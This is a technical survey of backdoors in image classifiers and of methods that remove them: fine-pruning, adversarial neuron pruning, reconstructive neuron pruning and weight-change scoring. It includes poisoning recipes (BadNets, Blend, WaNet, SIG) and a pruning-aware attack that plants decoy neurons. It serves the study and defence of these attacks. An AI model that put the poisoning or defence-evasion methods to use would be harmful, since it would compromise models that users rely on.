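# Erasing backdoors from trained neural networks by neuron perturbation and targeted unlearning

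## What a backdoored model is and what repairing one requires

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. On ordinary inputs, the network performs as its owner expects. When the trigger is present, a backdoored image classifier gives the answer the attacker chose, called the target label, whatever the picture shows. Many users are exposed to this threat because they pay a cloud service to train their models or download a finished network and adapt it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the attack for that setting in *BadNets*. They built a traffic-sign detector that worked normally but labelled a real stop sign as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence, when they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it.

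A defender can intervene before, during or after training. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *SoK* are used after training, to try to inspect or repair the finished model.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually implant a backdoor by poisoning, which means altering a small part of the training data so that ordinary training produces the backdoor. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, give a typical example using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes. They chose class 0, "plane", as the target label, took 5% of the training images from the other classes, pasted a 3×3 black-and-white checkerboard into the bottom right corner of each and changed its label to "plane". This moves 250 images out of each of the nine other classes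 and increases the plane class from 5,000 training images to 7,250. They then trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, normally for 200 epochs.

Training treats wrong labels the same as right ones. The relabelled frogs, trucks and ships have only the checkerboard in common, so the network can lower its loss on them most easily by learning to classify any image with the checkerboard as a plane. The finished model classified 93.73% of clean test images correctly and labelled 99.97% of triggered ones "plane". A user who tests it on held-out images sees nothing wrong, because none of them carries the trigger. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor.

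Experiments on repair often use the same few attacks. The simplest kind, now called "BadNets", puts a fixed patch in a fixed place on the image. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Blend, which mixes a pattern *k* into the whole picture *x* at a low ratio α, giving α*k* + (1 − α)*x*. The pattern can be a Hello Kitty drawing or random noise. In a face-recognition data set of about 600,000 images, 115 blended pictures were enough to make the model assign the target label to more than 80% of triggered faces.

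Two later attacks have no fixed pattern for a defender to find. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly with a fixed smooth warp and adds nothing to it. Forty people who had been told how the attack worked misjudged 28% of the images they inspected, compared with at most 7.7% for earlier triggers. The attacker also trains the network on images with other, random warps and their correct labels, so that it responds only to the chosen warp. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains a second network to generate a different trigger for every image, and trains the classifier to ignore a trigger generated for some other image.

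In a clean-label attack, every training label stays correct. SIG, introduced in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019), adds a faint sinusoidal signal to training images that already belong to the target class. Wu and Wang add it to 80% of the plane images. Abad and colleagues include Narcissus, another clean-label attack, in their comparison of defences. An all-to-all attack can use any trigger but has no single target label. The model classifies a triggered image of class *i* as class *i* + 1, and a triggered image of the last class as the first.

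Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers and found that BadNets and Blend were the attacks most often tested, while researchers had largely overlooked clean-label attacks. A defence with good results may therefore have been tested mostly against attacks that use visible triggers and wrong labels.

### What the defender has to work with

In the standard repair setting, the defender has the model's weights and a small clean set of trustworthy labelled examples, but does not have the original training data or know the trigger or target label. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) states the goal as *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*), where *f* is the repaired model and δ is the trigger. The repaired model must also stay accurate on clean inputs.

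They also assume that the clean set is far too small to train a good model from scratch, since a defender with enough data could replace the suspect network instead of repairing it. The experiments on CIFAR-10 typically use between 50 and 5,000 clean images. Abad and colleagues accept that defences in this field normally need some clean images, but they object to defences that need images from the original training data, which someone who downloads a public model will rarely have. Requiring new images of the same kind is more realistic.

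The defender in this setting doesn't have the trigger, so they can't directly test whether the repair removed the backdoor. Every success rate in this literature comes from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and therefore knew the trigger. A real defender can measure only accuracy on clean inputs, and has to decide from that when to stop the repair.

### Two ways to count a successful attack

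Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the target label. The CIFAR-10 test set holds 10,000 images, 1,000 per class, so Wu and Wang's model, with a clean accuracy of 93.73%, classifies 9,373 of them correctly. Its ASR is 99.97%, so it classifies about 8,997 of the 9,000 non-plane images as planes when they carry the checkerboard trigger.

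Wu and Wang leave the real planes out of that count. A plane that the model calls a plane is no success for the attacker, and including it changes what a perfect score looks like. Suppose a repaired model ignores the checkerboard altogether. It recognises 930 of the 1,000 planes and, through ordinary error, mistakes 70 of the other 9,000 images for planes. Without the planes its ASR is 70 out of 9,000, or 0.8%. With them it is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. The model is the same in both cases. For any attack with one target label on ten equal classes the two figures are related by

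ASR (all images) = 0.9 × ASR (target class left out) + 0.1 × share of triggered target-class images still labelled correctly.

Zeng and colleagues treat any attack success rate (ASR) of about 10% or lower on CIFAR-10 as equally good. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the threshold is about 2.3%. They describe these values as the rate at which random guessing would hit the target label. A sound classifier also scores roughly this when the test includes images from the target class. A gap of ten points between their figures and Wu and Wang's, where the ideal is close to zero, should therefore not be read as a difference in quality. This does not apply to all-to-all attacks, because no image starts out in the class the attacker wants for it. Including the target class then makes no difference, and an ASR of 10% reflects either ordinary misclassification or a backdoor that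 still works.

### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

The obvious repair is fine-tuning, which means training the network further on the clean set, at a low learning rate, in the hope that it forgets the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) explain in *Fine-Pruning* why this often fails. Gu and colleagues had found neurons in their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. A neuron here is a unit with its own weights and bias; in a convolutional network it is one output channel. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean image contributes nothing to the loss on those images, so gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on a speech-recognition network, where it lowered the ASR only from 77% to 43.5%.

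Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor survived even heavier retraining. They took a backdoored network for American road signs, replaced its fully connected layers and trained the new ones from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, and the old backdoor neurons still fired.

Fine-pruning, Liu and colleagues' remedy, removes the silent neurons and then fine-tunes the network. The defender runs the clean set through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then prunes, or removes, these neurons one by one, starting with the least active and stopping when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. Pruning next removes the neurons that respond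 only to the trigger, and the ASR collapses. In the three networks Liu and colleagues tested, this happened after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. Fine-tuning then restores some of the clean accuracy lost to pruning.

An attacker who expects pruning can defeat it if the defender doesn't also fine-tune. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, pruned its quiet neurons, trained the remaining ones on poisoned data, and then put the pruned neurons back as decoys, with lowered biases to keep them silent. A defender who prunes the quietest neurons removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor intact. On a face-recognition network attacked this way, pruning disabled the backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning does reach this backdoor, because the backdoor shares its neurons with normal behaviour and clean images produce gradients there. Pruning followed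 by fine-tuning left an ASR of 0% on face recognition against both the plain attack and the pruning-aware one. The corresponding figures were 2% and 0% on speech, and 29% and 37% on traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

Both baselines did worse in later tests, which Wu and Wang ran on CIFAR-10 with clean sets of three sizes. The table gives the remaining ASR as a percentage, averaged over five runs. For single-target attacks, the ASR excludes images from the target class.

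| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning: 5,000 / 500 / 50 clean images | Fine-pruning: 5,000 / 500 / 50 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97 | 2.60 / 11.70 / 82.58 | 1.83 / 5.34 / 30.71 |
| Blend | 100.0 | 0.86 / 47.17 / 100.0 | 0.38 / 65.39 / 99.95 |
| Input-aware, one target | 98.49 | 4.74 / 0.99 / 1.24 | 1.97 / 20.73 / 30.82 |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 92.88 | 1.91 / 1.36 / 14.69 | 6.60 / 32.36 / 42.38 |
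| SIG | 94.26 | 0.86 / 0.40 / 12.59 | 0.62 / 0.32 / 0.13 |

With 5,000 images, both methods worked, though fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by about six points on both BadNets and Blend. With 50 images, neither method weakened the Blend backdoor. With 500 images, doubling the fine-tuning learning rate lowered Blend's attack success rate to 10.2%, but clean accuracy fell by an average of seven points across the attacks.

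The table also shows that silent neurons cannot be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning alone removed most of the ASR in many of these cases, and it reduced the rate from 100% to 0% in Liu and colleagues' own face-recognition network. Some of the neurons that carry those backdoors must also respond to clean images, or fine-tuning could not have changed them. This is a problem for fine-pruning, which selects neurons to prune by their low activity on clean images. Against input-aware triggers, Nguyen and Tran found no stage of pruning at which clean accuracy was well above the ASR, and their WaNet networks behaved the same way.

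Fine-pruning results also vary widely between laboratories. Zeng and colleagues applied fine-pruning to a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 clean images and got an ASR of 96.66%, whereas Wu and Wang got 1.83%. The counting convention explains at most ten points of that gap. Zeng and colleagues used a small VGG network, a white square patch and a 20% poisoning rate, while Wu and Wang used a ResNet-18, a checkerboard patch and a 5% rate. These differences may explain the rest, as may either team's implementation. A defender could not have known in advance which result to expect.

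### Looking for the backdoor itself

Fine-tuning uses no information about the backdoor, and fine-pruning uses only a rule of thumb about where it is. Three later approaches search the model for signs of the backdoor. Wu and Wang's adversarial neuron pruning makes small worst-case changes to the neurons' weights and biases, then prunes the most sensitive neurons. Zeng and colleagues search for a universal perturbation, the single change that does the most damage when added to every input, and train the network to withstand it. The third approach reconstructs a trigger by optimisation, then fine-tunes the model on images that carry the trigger but have their correct labels, a step known as trigger unlearning.

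All three can bring the ASR close to its floor. A low ASR may mean that the repair removed the backdoor, so that the weights no longer contain a route from the trigger to the target label. But the repair may only have silenced the backdoor, in which case the tested trigger fails but the route remains, and a slightly altered trigger or a little further training brings the behaviour back. This is called reactivation, and a single ASR measurement on the original trigger cannot rule it out. Liu and colleagues raised a related worry in 2018. Fine-tuning continues training from a starting point that the attacker chose, and they could not rule out a starting point from which clean training settles nearby with the backdoor intact. They noted that adding enough random noise to the weights would certainly destroy the backdoor, but in the limit that amounts to training a new network from scratch.

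## Perturbing neurons to find and prune the backdoor

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are barely active on clean images. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP; Wu and Wang, 2021) instead perturbs the neurons, removes those most sensitive to the perturbation, and leaves the weights of the rest unchanged.

### Adversarial neuron perturbation

A neuron takes the outputs **h** of the previous layer, forms the weighted sum **w**·**h**, adds its bias *b* and passes the result through a nonlinear function σ. In most image classifiers σ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Wu and Wang multiply the weights by 1 + δ and the bias by 1 + ξ, so that the neuron's output becomes

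σ((1 + δ) **w**·**h** + (1 + ξ) *b*).

All the weights that feed one neuron share a single δ. A value of 0.1 makes each of them 10% larger, whatever its original size. The defender then looks for the most harmful changes to all *n* neurons at once:

max over δ, ξ ∈ [−ε, ε]ⁿ of *L*((1 + δ) ⊙ **w**, (1 + ξ) ⊙ **b**).

Here *L* is the average classification loss on the clean set, ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own factor, and ε is the budget, the largest relative change allowed. The calculation resembles the search for an adversarial example, except that the image stays fixed and the network changes. Both can be solved with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and clips any value that leaves the permitted range.

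Wu and Wang ran this search, with 300 steps of size 0.001, on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was clean, one had a BadNets backdoor and one had an input-aware backdoor. The backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one at every budget. They assigned most of the images they misclassified to class 0, the attacker's target label, although none of the images carried a trigger. The clean network assigned its misclassified images to other classes, such as class 3.

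Class imbalance does not explain the drift toward the target label. It was a possible cause because BadNets poisoning enlarges the plane class and shrinks the others, and a perturbed network might default to its most common class. To test this, Wu and Wang trained another clean network on a set with the same imbalance, filling the plane class with extra, correctly labelled planes. When perturbed, this network had an error rate close to that of the first clean network and classified far fewer images as planes than the BadNets network did. A network with the SIG backdoor also drifted to the target label, even though its training set was balanced.

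Later groups saw the same drift, but not in every setting. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed it on ResNet-18 in *BAN*, a method that uses neuron perturbation to detect backdoors, but the result varied a good deal between searches, which they suspected was due to the random starting points. Chai and Chen (2022) reproduced it in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* when they had enough clean images. With only ten, the perturbed network's predictions were spread fairly evenly over the classes, and on a small VGG network the drift did not show clearly. A defender who sees no drift therefore can't conclude that the model is clean.

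### One neuron worked by hand

Wu and Wang explain the drift by supposing that the neurons behind the backdoor output almost nothing on clean images, and that the right perturbation activates them. For example, a neuron with **w**·**h** = 0.5 and *b* = −0.6 has **w**·**h** + *b* = −0.1, so its ReLU output is 0. With a budget of ε = 0.4, the changes that raise this sum most are δ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.4. They change the **w**·**h** term to 0.7 and the bias to −0.36, so the neuron outputs 0.34. If this neuron's activity raises the target label's score, a clean image now produces some of the signal that normally requires the trigger.

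Perturbing a silent neuron within the budget cannot always activate it. Suppose one of the two terms is positive, with size *p*, and the other negative, with size *q*. The perturbation can activate the neuron only if (1 + ε)*p* > (1 − ε)*q*, which at ε = 0.4 means that *p* must exceed about 43% of *q*. In the example, *p* is 83% of *q*, well above this threshold. If both terms are negative, no relative change below 100% can make their sum positive, so the neuron stays silent unless changes in earlier layers alter **h**. Shrinking a negative weight or bias term in this case raises the sum before the ReLU but leaves the output at zero, although Wu and Wang remark that it still raises the neuron's output.

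Pruning sets a neuron's weights to zero, but Wu and Wang keep its bias to avoid further harm to clean accuracy. ANP first gives each neuron a mask *m* between 0 and 1, which makes the perturbed sum (*m* + δ) **w**·**h** + (1 + ξ) *b*. In the example, *m* = 0 gives 0.2 − 0.36 = −0.16, so the neuron's output stays at zero under the same perturbation that activated it before. The 0.2 remains because the formula adds δ to the mask. Even a fully masked neuron can therefore regain up to 40% of its original weights during the search, so the masked network has to withstand more than the neuron's removal. Any mask up to 0.32 keeps this neuron's output at zero.

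### How ANP fits the masks

The masks have to satisfy two demands at once, which Wu and Wang combine in one objective:

min over **m** ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ of α *L*(**m** ⊙ **w**, **b**) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ ∈ [−ε, ε]ⁿ of *L*((**m** + δ) ⊙ **w**, (1 + ξ) ⊙ **b**).

The first term is the loss of the masked network on ordinary clean images. It rises when the mask of a useful neuron falls, so minimising it keeps those masks high. The second term is the loss after the worst perturbation, and it falls when the masks shrink the neurons through which that perturbation raises the loss. The coefficient α balances the two terms, and Wu and Wang set it to 0.2, which puts four fifths of the weight on the perturbed loss. The repair is a minimax problem because the outer step minimises a loss that an inner step maximises.

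Pruning either keeps or removes each neuron, and there are too many combinations to try them all. ANP therefore fits masks with values anywhere from 0 to 1, and rounds them at the end. With the published settings, ANP runs as follows.

1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take a batch of 128 clean images and draw every δ and ξ at random between −0.4 and 0.4.
3. Compute how the loss changes with each δ and ξ. Move each one by 0.4 in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of its gradient, and clip the result to the range from −0.4 to 0.4.
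4. Hold this perturbation fixed and change the masks by one step of gradient descent on the full objective, with learning rate 0.2 and momentum 0.9. Clip the masks to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 iterations.
6. Prune the neurons whose mask is below 0.2. Reset all other masks to 1.

The random start matters most for silent neurons, which have no gradient for the sign step or fine-tuning to follow. In the worked example, about 30% of random starts make the sum positive, and the sign step can then increase it further. Two thousand iterations include many such starts.

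Batch normalisation, which most modern image classifiers use, requires a change to the method. It rescales each neuron's sum to a standard mean and spread across the batch, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Increasing the weights and bias by 40% also increases the sums by 40%, which the rescaling cancels exactly. Wu and Wang therefore perturb the learned scale and shift, which come after the rescaling, and adapt the masks similarly. Chai and Chen point out that pruning at this point removes everything a channel carries, including whatever helps with clean images, and that this is likely to harm networks with few layers more.

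ANP can work with a small clean set because it fits few parameters. It learns one mask per neuron, and a ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons by Wu and Wang's count, compared with about 11 million weights. With 500 clean images, that is fewer than ten masks per image, compared with about 22,000 weights. If all the weights were free to change, they could fit the 500 images in many ways that would damage the features the network learned from its full training set, whereas masks can only keep or weaken existing features.

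### The main experiment

Wu and Wang tested ANP on ResNet-18 networks with six backdoors and gave every defence the same 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. Five of the attacks are BadNets, Blend, SIG and the two forms of the input-aware attack. The sixth, which they call the clean-label attack, puts a checkerboard in each corner of 80% of the plane images. The attacker also adds adversarial noise to these images to make the planes harder to recognise, so that the network relies more on the checkerboards.

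They compared ANP with fine-tuning, fine-pruning and mode connectivity repair, which searches for a better network on a curve joining two backdoored ones in weight space. The table gives the remaining ASR as a percentage, averaged over five runs and counted as before. The fine-tuning column uses the doubled learning rate.

| | Fine-tuning, high rate | Mode connectivity repair | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
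| BadNets | 2.95 | 5.70 | 0.45 |
| Blend | 10.20 | 13.57 | 0.46 |
| Input-aware, one target | 1.70 | 30.23 | 0.88 |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 1.83 | 35.17 | 0.86 |
| Clean-label | 1.17 | 12.77 | 3.98 |
| SIG | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Mean ASR | 3.04 | 16.33 | 1.15 |
| Mean loss of clean accuracy, in points | 7.04 | 7.70 | 1.47 |

ANP brought the ASR below 1% on five of the six attacks. Fine-tuning at the high rate came fairly close on average, but lost nearly five times as much clean accuracy. Fine-pruning lost 2.00 points of clean accuracy, slightly more than ANP, and left a mean ASR of 21.3%. Fine-tuning at the standard rate lost 3.53 points and left a mean ASR of 12.4%. ANP took about four minutes, fine-tuning a minute and a half, and fine-pruning 24 minutes.

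ANP had two weaker results that the averages don't show. On the clean-label attack, fine-tuning at the high rate and fine-pruning (3.40%) both left a lower ASR than ANP, whose result there also varied most between runs. On BadNets, ANP lost 3.53 points of clean accuracy, more than twice as much as fine-pruning. With 5,000 clean images, ANP's accuracy loss fell below one point on every attack, and even with 50 images its ASR stayed below 6%.

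The method's inventors produced all these figures in 2021, using one data set and one main architecture. When Xu and colleagues ran ANP at its default settings in 2024, also on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 2.13% on BadNets but 97.24% on Blend.

### Perturbation, steps and budget

Wu and Wang tested whether masks fitted to clean images would work as well without the perturbation. They set α to 1, which removes the perturbed term, and repaired the BadNets network again. The ASR stayed high throughout the optimisation and no mask came near zero, whereas with perturbation a distinct group of masks fell to zero. They then pruned neurons in order from the smallest mask upwards, instead of using the threshold. Both versions lost the backdoor once more than 5% of the neurons had been pruned. Without perturbation, clean accuracy fell sharply at the same point, because useful neurons were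 mixed in with the backdoor ones. The perturbation therefore mainly helps separate backdoor neurons from useful ones.

The next ablation varied the number of steps ANP takes to approximate the worst perturbation. ANP normally takes one, but more steps should bring it closer to the true maximum. Wu and Wang tried one, two, five and ten steps on the Blend backdoor, with a small budget and with the standard one.

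| Steps in the inner search | ASR at ε = 0.1 | Clean accuracy at ε = 0.1 | ASR at ε = 0.4 | Clean accuracy at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.19 | 93.62 | 0.46 | 93.44 |
| 2 | 13.40 | 93.07 | 1.30 | 94.07 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 92.95 | 5.30 | 93.57 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 92.72 | 31.34 | 94.28 |

At the small budget, extra steps helped as expected. At the standard budget they made the defense worse, and ten steps raised the ASR from 0.46% to 31.34% even though ANP pruned more neurons. Wu and Wang explain that a large budget makes many neurons sensitive, so a thorough search flags too many for ANP to isolate those that belong to the backdoor.

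If that is right, solving the stated objective more exactly can produce a worse repair, and ANP's success at ε = 0.4 depends partly on using a single step. Ten steps at ε = 0.4 gave the highest clean accuracy in the table. A real defender can't measure the ASR, so they would have good reason to choose that setting, which leaves a backdoor that works on almost a third of triggered images.

With one step, a wider range of the other settings worked, at least on BadNets. The ASR stayed below 4% for every α up to 0.6, and clean accuracy stayed at or above 90% for every α from 0.1 upwards. Budgets between 0.2 and 0.7 gave usable results, although the ASR at 0.2 was still 7.45%, and larger budgets reduced accuracy too much. Varying α had much the same effect on Blend and the clean-label attack as on BadNets. Wu and Wang therefore suggest that a defender plant a known backdoor in a model of their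 own, tune ANP on it, and use the same settings on the suspect model. This assumes that the unknown attack responds like the known one.

ANP also doesn't need its full 2,000 iterations. The results after 100 iterations were comparable to those after 2,000 if the defender pruned less than about 8% of the neurons. After 20 iterations, pruning the 4% of neurons with the smallest masks reduced the ASR to 6.28%, with clean accuracy at 86.65%. Pruning more than 10% at that stage made the ASR rise again, because the masks had not yet separated the two kinds of neuron.

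### Other architectures and the choice of threshold

Wu and Wang repeated the BadNets experiment on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones. No single pruning fraction suited every network. ResNet-18 lost its backdoor only after ANP removed 5% of its neurons, but pruning more than 5% cost MobileNet-V2 a lot of clean accuracy. Pruning by mask value worked better across networks, with any threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 giving high accuracy and low ASR on all four.

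MobileNet-V2 needed a smaller perturbation budget. The optimisation failed to converge at ε = 0.4, so Wu and Wang halved the budget to 0.2. The original budget had worked across six attacks on ResNet-18 but was too large for the first low-capacity network they tried. A defender would probably notice a failure to converge, since it shows in the loss on clean images. Knowing how far to reduce the budget is harder, because on ResNet-18 a single step with too small a budget left the Blend backdoor with an ASR of 65%. Chai and Chen similarly struggled to find any threshold that gave their small VGG network both high accuracy and a low ASR.

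The choice of threshold also affects how to interpret other papers' results for ANP. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, examined BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, and found that it chooses ANP's threshold using the ASR on the test set, which a real defender would not have. They then tested ANP on models without a backdoor, trained with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant one. ANP lowered the clean accuracy of these models by 2.49 points on average with the benchmark's choice of threshold, and by 6.44 points with a rule that never uses the ASR. Wu and Wang's fixed threshold of 0.2 avoids tuning to each attack's ASR, because it is the same for every attack.

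### Are backdoor neurons silent on clean images?

Wu and Wang assume, without measuring, that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images. They take the idea from Liu and colleagues, who call a neuron dormant when its output is exactly zero. Liu and colleagues' evidence included a face-recognition network whose trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. Some neurons in its last convolutional layer had low average activation on ordinary faces and high average activation on faces with the sunglasses.

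One of Wu and Wang's ablations is evidence against strict dormancy, though not conclusive. When α = 1, the mask of a strictly silent neuron gets no gradient and should stay at its starting value of 1, so pruning from the smallest mask upwards would reach such neurons last. Yet the backdoor disappeared after roughly the first 5% of neurons were pruned. Wu and Wang explain this by saying that the backdoor neurons had slightly smaller masks than the others, which would mean that they were affecting the output on clean images. However, clean accuracy was falling too, so general damage to the network may have broken the backdoor.

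Direct measurements also suggest that backdoor neurons need not be silent on clean images. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues fed 1,000 images, with and without the trigger, to a backdoored ResNet-18 and recorded the values that reach the nonlinear function. In a typical benign neuron, the clean and triggered images gave nearly the same distribution. In a typical backdoor neuron, they formed two separate clusters with different means. The trigger clearly shifts such a neuron's values a long way, but that can happen even if the clean values are above zero.

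In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of attacks, using eleven ResNet-18 networks that each had a different backdoor. They used an attribution method to pick the 1% of neurons in one late layer that mattered most for triggered images. In all eleven networks, these neurons responded much more strongly to triggered images than to clean ones. This is partly expected, because the neurons were chosen for their importance on triggered images, but it does show that the contrast exists in many kinds of backdoor. Cheng and colleagues add that some backdoor neurons also help to recognise ordinary features, and that recent attacks are designed to hide the backdoor in such neurons.

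Clean-label attacks may depend on hybrid neurons more than other attacks do. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tests a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The experimenters pruned the least active neurons of the second-to-last layer until clean accuracy had fallen by four points. The ASR did not change in three of their test cases. The largest drops in the others were 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 14 and 27. They conclude that the network had learned the trigger with neurons it was already using for its normal task. They inferred this from the failure of pruning, without examining the neurons directly, and spiking networks differ a good deal from a ResNet. In Wu and Wang's experiments, ANP did worst on one clean-label attack but best on another, SIG.

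ANP can find a backdoor neuron that is not dormant. If the bias in the worked example is changed to −0.3, the neuron outputs 0.2 on a clean image before any perturbation and 0.7 − 0.18 = 0.52 at ε = 0.4. If the neuron's activity raises the target label's score, this increase pushes the prediction toward that label, and the search will use it. Xu and colleagues explain the drift as a shortcut from backdoor neurons to the target label, which does not require the neurons to be silent first.

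Removing such a neuron is harder than finding it because ANP's final step either keeps or prunes the whole neuron. Pruning a dormant neuron does not hurt clean accuracy, but pruning a hybrid one also removes its contribution to clean images. The first term of the objective therefore pushes a hybrid neuron's mask up while the second pushes it down. Cheng and colleagues' main objection to pruning is that, with hybrid neurons, the defender must either give up clean accuracy or leave part of the backdoor in place.

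## Other ways to single out backdoor neurons

ANP perturbs the network to find its most sensitive neurons and then prunes those neurons entirely. Four later methods also use a small set of clean data to find the neurons behind the backdoor, but they either rely on a different signal or alter the neurons less drastically than pruning does.

### Unlearning the clean task, then recovering it

In reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), the defender damages the network's ordinary abilities on purpose and then checks which neurons get in the way of restoring them. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, give this procedure:

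1. Train the backdoored network in reverse on the clean set. Gradient ascent changes every weight to raise the loss, until accuracy on those images falls to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. This took between 5 and 15 passes through the images.
2. Freeze the damaged weights and give each neuron a mask that starts at 1. Train only the masks, on the same images, to lower the loss again, and clip them to the range from 0 to 1.
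3. Return to the original backdoored network and prune the neurons whose masks ended below a threshold.

The recovery step has to be coarser than the unlearning step. If recovery could change every weight, it would largely reverse the unlearning and fail to expose the backdoor neurons. Recovery therefore uses a mask, which can only scale whole neurons ("filters" in the paper). The unlearning is just as necessary. When Li and colleagues fitted masks without it, the BadNets backdoor kept an ASR of 100%.

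They describe the neurons with low masks as backdoor neurons that the recovery step repurposed to replace lost clean features. But a mask that starts at 1 and cannot exceed 1 can only weaken its neuron. The recovery step probably lowers these masks simply because the unlearned network pushes clean images toward the target label, and weakening the neurons responsible quickly lowers the loss.

The unlearned network tends to give every clean image the target label. Li and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning removes the function of the clean neurons, leaving only the backdoor class. Another reason is probably that unlearning trains the network to increase its loss. Any wrong answer does this, and a backdoored network already has a strong pathway to the target label. The stopping rule is consistent with the network giving every image one label, since a network that labels every CIFAR-10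 image a plane is right exactly 10% of the time.

A defender can therefore identify the target label from the unlearned network. This worked in every trial against ten attacks, whereas Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs triggers, identified the label in only 15% of trials on SIG. However, the trials covered only backdoored models, all with class 0 as the target. A clean model might also settle on one class after unlearning, so the trials don't establish that the method can tell backdoored models from clean ones.

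Li and colleagues compared RNP with ANP on twelve attacks, using ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images. RNP left a mean ASR of 5.03% and clean accuracy of 92.18%, compared with 14.25% and 90.64% for ANP. Much of the ASR gap comes from one attack, feature collision, which optimises the backdoor's features to coincide with clean ones. RNP left an ASR of 1.80% on that attack and ANP left 74.75%. Without it, the mean ASR is 5.3% for RNP and 8.7% for ANP. ANP did better on three attacks, including the input-aware one, where it left 9.20% against RNP's 15.24%.

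RNP is sensitive to its pruning threshold. On BadNets, a threshold of 0.65 pruned 23 neurons and left an ASR of 81%, while 0.7 pruned 41 and left 0.2%. Clean accuracy was similar at both thresholds (92.80% and 92.22%), so a defender could hardly have told from it that 0.65 was too low. Li and colleagues suggest pruning until clean accuracy has dropped by about two points, which would have pruned enough neurons here.

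RNP also works less well when the attacker poisons few images. With 500 poisoned training images instead of 5,000, it reduced the BadNets ASR to 5.29% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.67% to 84.8%. With 250 poisoned images, accuracy fell to 56.3%. Li and colleagues suspect that such backdoors are better hidden among clean neurons. ANP did worse in the same test, though this may be partly due to how Li and colleagues ran it. At a 5% poisoning rate, their run of ANP lost almost 14 points of accuracy, whereas Wu and Wang's lost 3.5 with the same poisoning rate and number of clean images.

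More clean data can make RNP worse. When the clean set grew to 5,000 images, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% on the input-aware attack and a clean-label attack. Li and colleagues think the likely cause is that these triggers cover the whole image and may be confused with clean features. Unlearning on more clean images would then make RNP more likely to prune useful neurons.

### Scoring neurons by how far their weights move

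Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, use the same kind of unlearning but skip the recovery step. They score each neuron *k* by the total distance its weights travel while the network unlearns the clean images:

NWC(*k*) = Σᵢ |θ(unlearned)ₖᵢ − θ(backdoored)ₖᵢ|,

where *i* runs over the neuron's individual weights and NWC stands for neuron weight change. They then compared this score with one that a real defender could not compute, the weight change when the network unlearns triggered images instead. The two were strongly correlated on BadNets, WaNet, the input-aware attack and SSBA, an attack that hides a different faint pattern in each image.

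This seems to contradict RNP. Li and colleagues hold that clean unlearning leaves the backdoor neurons mostly unchanged, and that anyone who pruned without the recovery step should remove the neurons that change least, whereas Lin and colleagues remove the ones that change most. Lin and colleagues' activation measurements suggest why both groups could see the backdoor survive. During clean unlearning, the backdoor neurons responded more strongly to triggered images, while their responses to clean images changed only slightly. The weights of these neurons may therefore change a lot in a way that strengthens the backdoor. Li and colleagues did test pruning without recovery, but clean accuracy was at most 40.5% afterwards, so the near-zero ASR is weak evidence about which neurons carried the backdoor.

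*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) also supports the weight-change view, though it examines only the output layer. After unlearning, two output neurons had outlier scores of 23.20 and 12.43, far above the cut-off of 3.5.

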